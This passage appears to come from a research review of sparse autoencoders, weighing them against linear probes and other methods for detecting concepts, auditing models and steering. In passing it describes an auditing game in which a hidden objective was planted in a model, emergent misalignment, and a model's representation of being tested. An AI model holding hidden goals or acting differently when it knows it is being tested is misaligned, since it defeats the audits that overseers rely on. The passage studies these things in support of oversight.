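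As a test, researchers hid ten unusual texts among 990 ordinary ones, including some written in Croatian with many emojis and others that discussed baseball rules in slang. The SAE recovered these combinations of traits. A language model that read the whole set and listed correlations found them only some of the time, depending on the order of the texts. A person using the SAE still has to look through many pairs.

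Jiang and colleagues also searched the training data of Tulu-3, an openly released model, for spurious correlations. They found that mathematics questions in a certain format make the model include the phrase "I hope it is correct" in its answer. The model had learned this quirk, and nobody had set out to test for it. Anyone could confirm it by giving the model such questions, so the SAE's contribution was to show where to look.

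### Auditing models

Developers would most like to find dangerous faults they don't yet know about. In 2025, Marks and colleagues used an "auditing game" to test whether this is possible. They planted a hidden objective in a model and had teams look for it. Semantic search, which finds passages in the training data that are similar in meaning to a query, was a good baseline for this task, although SAEs had at first seemed to be the best tool.

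Marks concluded that understanding training data without interpretability is easier than he had realised, and that this lowers the value of interpretability in general more than that of SAEs in particular. He thought the probe that found the full stops mainly lowered the value of SAEs relative to another interpretability method, since using a probe to explore a dataset is arguably interpretability too.

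Semantic search needs the training data, which outside auditors of a commercial model seldom have. Another participant in the discussion thought methods that examine only a model's outputs can now answer many questions about its behaviour, but might not always be able to. The participant was still unsure whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses than these methods, which don't require training an SAE.

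SAEs have also helped to explain faults that people had already noticed. In 2025, OpenAI used them to study emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of bad answers starts to misbehave on unrelated questions. OpenAI found "persona" latents behind the change. Researchers had first discovered emergent misalignment by questioning models.

Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is a clearer case of looking inside a model and finding something that behavioural tests had missed. Researchers suppressed the model's representation of being tested, but they used a difference-in-means direction to do it, a simple baseline that SAEs did not beat.

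None of these cases shows an SAE revealing a serious fault that behavioural tests had missed and a simpler method could not have found. The discoveries about Grok-4 and Tulu-3 come closest to being new, but they concern harmless habits that are visible in the models' output.

Anthropic still develops SAEs. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) describe them as "a valuable tool" and introduce a version that averages over whole turns of a conversation. But there are now other ways to explore a model without choosing a concept first. Activation Oracles, a December 2025 project listed on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, trains language models to answer questions about their own activations in ordinary language. A researcher can then ask what an activation represents instead of reading a list of latents, although a fluent answer may still be wrong.

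In December 2026, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but that translating activations into text was looking tractable. He did not yet consider such translation tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

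## Why the simple methods won

SAEs did better when nobody had named the concept in advance. Researchers disagree about why. Some explanations imply that a better SAE would beat the simple methods, while others imply that even a perfect one might not.

### Lost information

An SAE computes its latents from the model's activation *x*, and its reconstruction from the latents. It can therefore lose information about a concept but can't add any. If *C* is the concept and *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another, then

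$$I(C;\hat{x}) \le I(C;f(x)) \le I(C;x)$$

Peng and colleagues suggest this as a reason SAEs do worse than simple methods at detection. Google DeepMind's probes on the reconstruction confirm that an SAE can lose information a detector needs.

But the inequality applies to the best possible classifier with unlimited data. An activation can't contain more information about a concept than the text it was computed from, yet researchers probe activations because the concept is easier to read there. Latents might make it easier still. Kantamneni and Engels knew about the loss but hoped that, in difficult conditions, using a few meaningful latents would more than make up for it.

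A linear probe may also be unable to use all the information in an activation. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* gives the example of a million possible concepts, with 100 active at once. A method that exploits this sparsity needs about 920 dimensions to recover the active concepts, whereas a linear readout needs about 20,000. A typical model has around 4,000, so a good dictionary could in principle recover concepts that a linear probe would miss.

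Which information an SAE loses also matters. Saraswatula and Klindt found in 2025 that SAEs trained on whitened activations, which are rescaled so that every direction varies equally, were worse at reconstruction but better at sparse probing (cited in Delisle and Tan, 2026, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*).

Delisle and Tan's own results suggest how this can happen. In many models, a few huge activation values put most of the variance along a single direction. If that direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

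$$\text{unexplained share of the rest} \approx \frac{\text{unexplained share overall}}{1-w_1}$$

One set of SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the highest-variance directions unexplained. This problem was smallest in the Gemma 2 models, which most of the downstream tests used.

### When a few latents help and when they hurt

Suppose one latent matches the concept of danger, and six others respond to formatting quirks that happen to accompany the harmful training examples. Their directions are at right angles, so a dense probe can weight each one separately. Suppose the probe weights each latent by how much that latent differs between the two classes, giving 2 for danger and 1 for each quirk.

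| Request | Danger latent | Each of six quirks | Dense probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in training | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Harmless, in training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful, new source | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Harmless, new source | 0 | 1 | 6 |

The dense probe gets both new requests wrong with a cut-off of 5, halfway between the training scores. A probe limited to the latent with the largest difference, danger, gets both right.

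Now suppose there are eight equally common kinds of harm, each with its own latent, and no latent for harm in general. None of the eight is active on harmless requests. A probe with two latents detects a quarter of the harmful requests and can only guess at the others, so its AUROC is

$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.5 = 0.625$$

A dense probe can add up all eight directions and score 1.0.

Both situations occur in real models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) builds a dictionary directly from the matrix that turns a model's final activation into scores for each token, with no training. Its entries detect types of token, so no single entry detects sports articles, and a probe has to combine many entries to recognise one. A Gemma Scope SAE gathers document-level concepts into fewer units, so it classifies documents better when the probe can use only a few, but the dictionary catches up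 at *k* = 50.

SAE latents divide up some concepts, such as refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) finds that one model's refusal direction corresponds to several latents, including ones for apology, polite phrasing and official-sounding language. Only one of them produces the word that opens a refusal.

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether latents can separate answerable questions from unanswerable ones. The best single latents had an accuracy of about 0.8 on familiar data, compared with 0.9 for linear probes. Combinations of latents were closer in direction to the probes than single latents were, as one would expect if the concept spans several latents. Results on unfamiliar data varied widely, and a few latents matched the linear probe on one dataset.

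### Google DeepMind's four hypotheses

Smith and colleagues expected harmful intent to resemble the danger example, but their sparse probes generalised worse than the dense one. They proposed four explanations, which lead to different predictions.

| Hypothesis | Would a better SAE help? | What else should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful intent is not a simple function of a few concepts | No | Probes need many latents, even with a perfect SAE |
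| The SAE's latents are not clean | Yes | Latents fail on cases that their descriptions cover |
| Needed directions are missing | Yes | Even a probe on the whole reconstruction does worse |
| Spurious patterns have latents too | Not necessarily | Removing those latents by hand improves the probe |

If the first hypothesis is correct, SAEs may have a fundamental problem, since people want to detect concepts like harmful intent. Or the concept may be fuzzy and depend on the values of whoever labels the data. But Smith and colleagues point out that a linear probe should then have had trouble generalising, and it had almost none. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) offers a theory of why linear probes succeed, based on constraints in the models' architecture.

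The 113-dataset study gives the first hypothesis some support, because SAE probes did better on simple datasets for which the SAE had one highly relevant latent. Chanin's audit used artificial data, which can be designed to meet that condition. Some tasks were to detect a single known feature, and others were to detect a combination, such as either of two features. He included combinations because a human concept like "the letter L" might be two features in a model, one for the capital and one for the lower case. On single features that the SAE should have learned, probes with 16 latents were almost always right. If such a probe does badly on a real concept, then the concept is probably not a single feature that the SAE has learned, at least when training data are plentiful and the test data are similar.

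This seems to conflict with *SynthSAEBench*, where linear probes clearly beat the best SAE although every target was a single feature. But *SynthSAEBench* calculated the SAE's F1 from one latent, counted as "on" whenever it was active at all, and many of the features were rare. Suppose a latent detects every case of a feature that occurs 1% of the time and gives false alarms on 0.5% of the rest. With equal numbers of positive and negative examples, as in Chanin's tests, its accuracy is 99.75%. At the feature's natural frequency, a third of its detections are wrong and its F1 is only 0.80. Part of the SAE's disadvantage may therefore come from latents that activate slightly too easily, which is a lack of cleanliness.

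Feature absorption and the living-room latent that worked only in English are already evidence of unclean latents. *SynthSAEBench* attributes some of the problem to the size of the SAEs. Its SAEs have only a quarter as many latents as there are features, and an SAE that is too small can reduce its reconstruction error by mixing several features in one latent. Researchers believe that SAEs for real language models also always have fewer latents than there are features.

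*Stop Probing, Start Coding* separates the faults of an SAE's dictionary (its learned directions) from those of its encoder. It used artificial activations in which certain concepts never occurred together during training, then tested on the missing combinations whether one concept could be identified as strongly present. A slow search for the best sparse combination of concepts, using the true directions, gave about 97% accuracy with up to 10,000 concepts. The same search with the SAE's learned directions did no better than the SAE's own encoder, because many of those directions were badly wrong. More training data did not fix this.

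Linear probes had trouble with the new combinations too. With 500 concepts or fewer, the slow method learned a good dictionary of its own and was 92% accurate, compared with 83% for the linear probe. With more concepts, it learned a poor dictionary and was less accurate than the probe. Its small gains on real text may therefore come from its dictionary, so they don't show that a better encoder alone would fix an SAE's problems. No public benchmark of real text holds out combinations of concepts this way, so nobody knows how often the problem arises in practice.

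The clearest evidence for missing directions is the loss that Google DeepMind measured in its SAE's reconstructions. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, an SAE learns the most common features in its training data first and adds rarer ones as it grows. A small dictionary would then miss concepts that are rare in that data. This fits the improvement Smith and colleagues saw after training their SAEs on chat data, but it fits less well with the 113-dataset study, where dictionary size hardly affected the probes.

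In the 113-dataset study, removing spurious latents by hand recovered little of the lost performance. Smith and colleagues had in effect done the same by cleaning their data before the test. They guess that a mixture of the four hypotheses is true. The artificial tests most strongly support the explanation that what SAEs learn is faulty, but they can't show how many of the concepts people care about are simple.

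### The advantage of labels

Another explanation is that the winning methods were fitted to the target concept. A dense probe or a difference-in-means direction is computed from labelled examples of that concept, whereas an SAE learns its dictionary without being given a target concept. One reader of Google DeepMind's post called the linear probe "in some sense the optimal tool for the job" if the labelled data are clean.

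This is a reasonable objection to treating the tests as a measure of how well SAEs find a model's own concepts. Replying in the comments on Kantamneni and Engels' post, one person accepts that an SAE could produce these results if it captured the model's concepts faithfully but not the ones people want, but adds that this would still make SAEs much less useful for practical tasks.

Labels can't explain all the losses, though. The sparse probes used the same labels as the dense ones, to choose latents and to set their weights. In AxBench, choosing latents with labels removed most of the SAE's disadvantage in detection but did not improve steering. Prompting, which needs no labelled examples, did best in the steering test. In MIB's tests of editing, neurons usually did better than latents, although both had the same help from labelled data and neither had been designed around the target concept.

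For someone choosing a tool, the comparison is fair whenever labels are as easy to get as they were in AxBench. Labels for some concepts are much harder to get, and some may be impossible to collect.

### Marks and Nanda

In the exchange that Marks copied from the social network X, Nanda also described three early hopes for SAEs: that they would find things nobody expected, represent concepts crisply, and break activations down completely. He still considered the first promising. His team thought it had tested the other two, and he thought a complete and crisp set of concepts "should have worked better".

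Marks's objection that even a perfect SAE might not help a sparse probe applies to both of those. The artificial data support him only in part. In *SynthSAEBench*, a perfect SAE would have an F1 of 1.0, only 0.026 above the linear probe. But when concepts appeared in new combinations, using the true directions beat the linear probe by 14 percentage points on the smaller problems. In both cases the target was one of the true features. Marks's claim is harder to dispute for a concept like harmful intent, which may combine many features.

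He also thought people were drawing conclusions about the wrong thing. In his view, poor reconstruction or unclear latents should lower people's opinion of SAEs in particular. A good new baseline for a task on which SAEs had seemed best makes the SAE's success less impressive and weakens the case for interpretability. When an ordinary method that involves no interpretability beats an SAE, he thought the result should almost always count against interpretability as a whole.

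Marks puts most linear probes in the last group. He doesn't consider a probe interpretability if researchers use it only to classify texts and never examine or use its direction. By this standard, SAEs' losses on probing tasks suggest that detecting harmful requests doesn't require understanding the model. Difference-in-means steering, however, edits the model along a direction in its activations, so its higher score in AxBench counts more specifically against SAEs.

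Nanda considered losing to linear probes on a task that people care about "still a knock against SAEs". He based his case partly on the size of the gap, but that depended on how many latents the probe used. The gap was large with a single latent and small with five or more.

Arthur Conmy, another member of the team, agreed with most of what Marks said. He had become less optimistic about interpretability in general, but still thought SAEs had achieved too little for the effort the field had put into them.

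The two positions are largely compatible. Someone deciding how to monitor a chatbot can follow Nanda and use the probe, but a funder considering better SAEs needs to know which of the four hypotheses is true, because money spent on cleaner latents won't help if the concept is inherently complicated.

### SAEs as a kind of clustering

Senthooran Rajamanoharan, who co-wrote Google DeepMind's post, now thinks of SAEs as similar to clustering, which sorts data into groups that aren't defined in advance. Such methods are useful for a first look at a model or a dataset, but they may omit a group or draw its boundary in an odd place. He expects a supervised method to give better results once someone has a hypothesis. He no longer sees SAEs as a way to discover the "true representational directions" of a model.

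Marks largely agreed and said he had always treated SAEs this way. He thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, rough understanding should already be useful. But he accepted that many people had hoped SAEs would lead to a complete and accurate list of a model's concepts, and that they had good reason to be disappointed.

The clustering view explains why SAEs do better at discovery than at detection. It also fits the finding that two SAEs trained from different random seeds can share only 30% of their latents, because there is often more than one sensible way to group the same data.

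Peng, Kleinberg and Garg defend the more ambitious view. Assuming that activations are sparse sums of fixed features and that the features occur in enough different combinations, they prove that any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many entries for one input. They compare this to a language with a single word for "tree beside a sidewalk". The word saves space, but describing a tree with no sidewalk then takes a second word to cancel the sidewalk.

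A test of the theory used SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents, trained on embeddings of whole texts from two models. About 70% of the features in an SAE with roughly 4,000 latents reappeared in every larger one. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, while PCA directions mostly shared none. Some general features disappeared as the SAE grew, then returned at larger sizes. These results suggest that the groups are not arbitrary, although they come from text embeddings, whereas most downstream tests use token-by-token activations.

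Some of the disagreement between SAEs also comes from how researchers train them. Delisle and Tan found that different SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction in a model's activations from different sets of latents. In GPT-2, only about 6% of the 50 latents with the largest effect on the model's predictions reappeared in another training run. A small penalty on the latents' total strength raised this to 95%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. But even when they removed the dominant direction, only 44% to 68% of all latents reappeared, depending on the model.

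### Thoughts that labels can't isolate

Marks attributes only about 35% of the expected value of interpretability to discovering problems nobody anticipated. He thinks most of the value lies in overseeing a model's thinking when no available data isolate the part that matters.

Suppose researchers want a probe for what a model believes, and can label only statements whose truth they know. Let *T* be 1 if the model believes a statement and *H* be 1 if it expects people to believe it. A probe could learn any mixture of the two:

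$$\text{score} = a\,T + (1-a)\,H$$

If *T* and *H* are equal throughout the training data, every value of *a* fits the labels equally well. Neither more examples of the same kind nor a better classifier will help. The choice of *a* matters only later, when the model knows something that people don't. Someone who could read the latents' descriptions might be able to keep the latents for *T* and delete those for *H*.

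SHIFT was meant to solve this kind of problem. The downstream tests mostly did not address it, because they supplied labels for the target concept and let an algorithm choose the latents. But SHIFT also needs an SAE with separate, correctly described latents for the two beliefs, and an SAE may not learn them. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* found that its SAEs learned the wrong directions even when every concept had its own direction.
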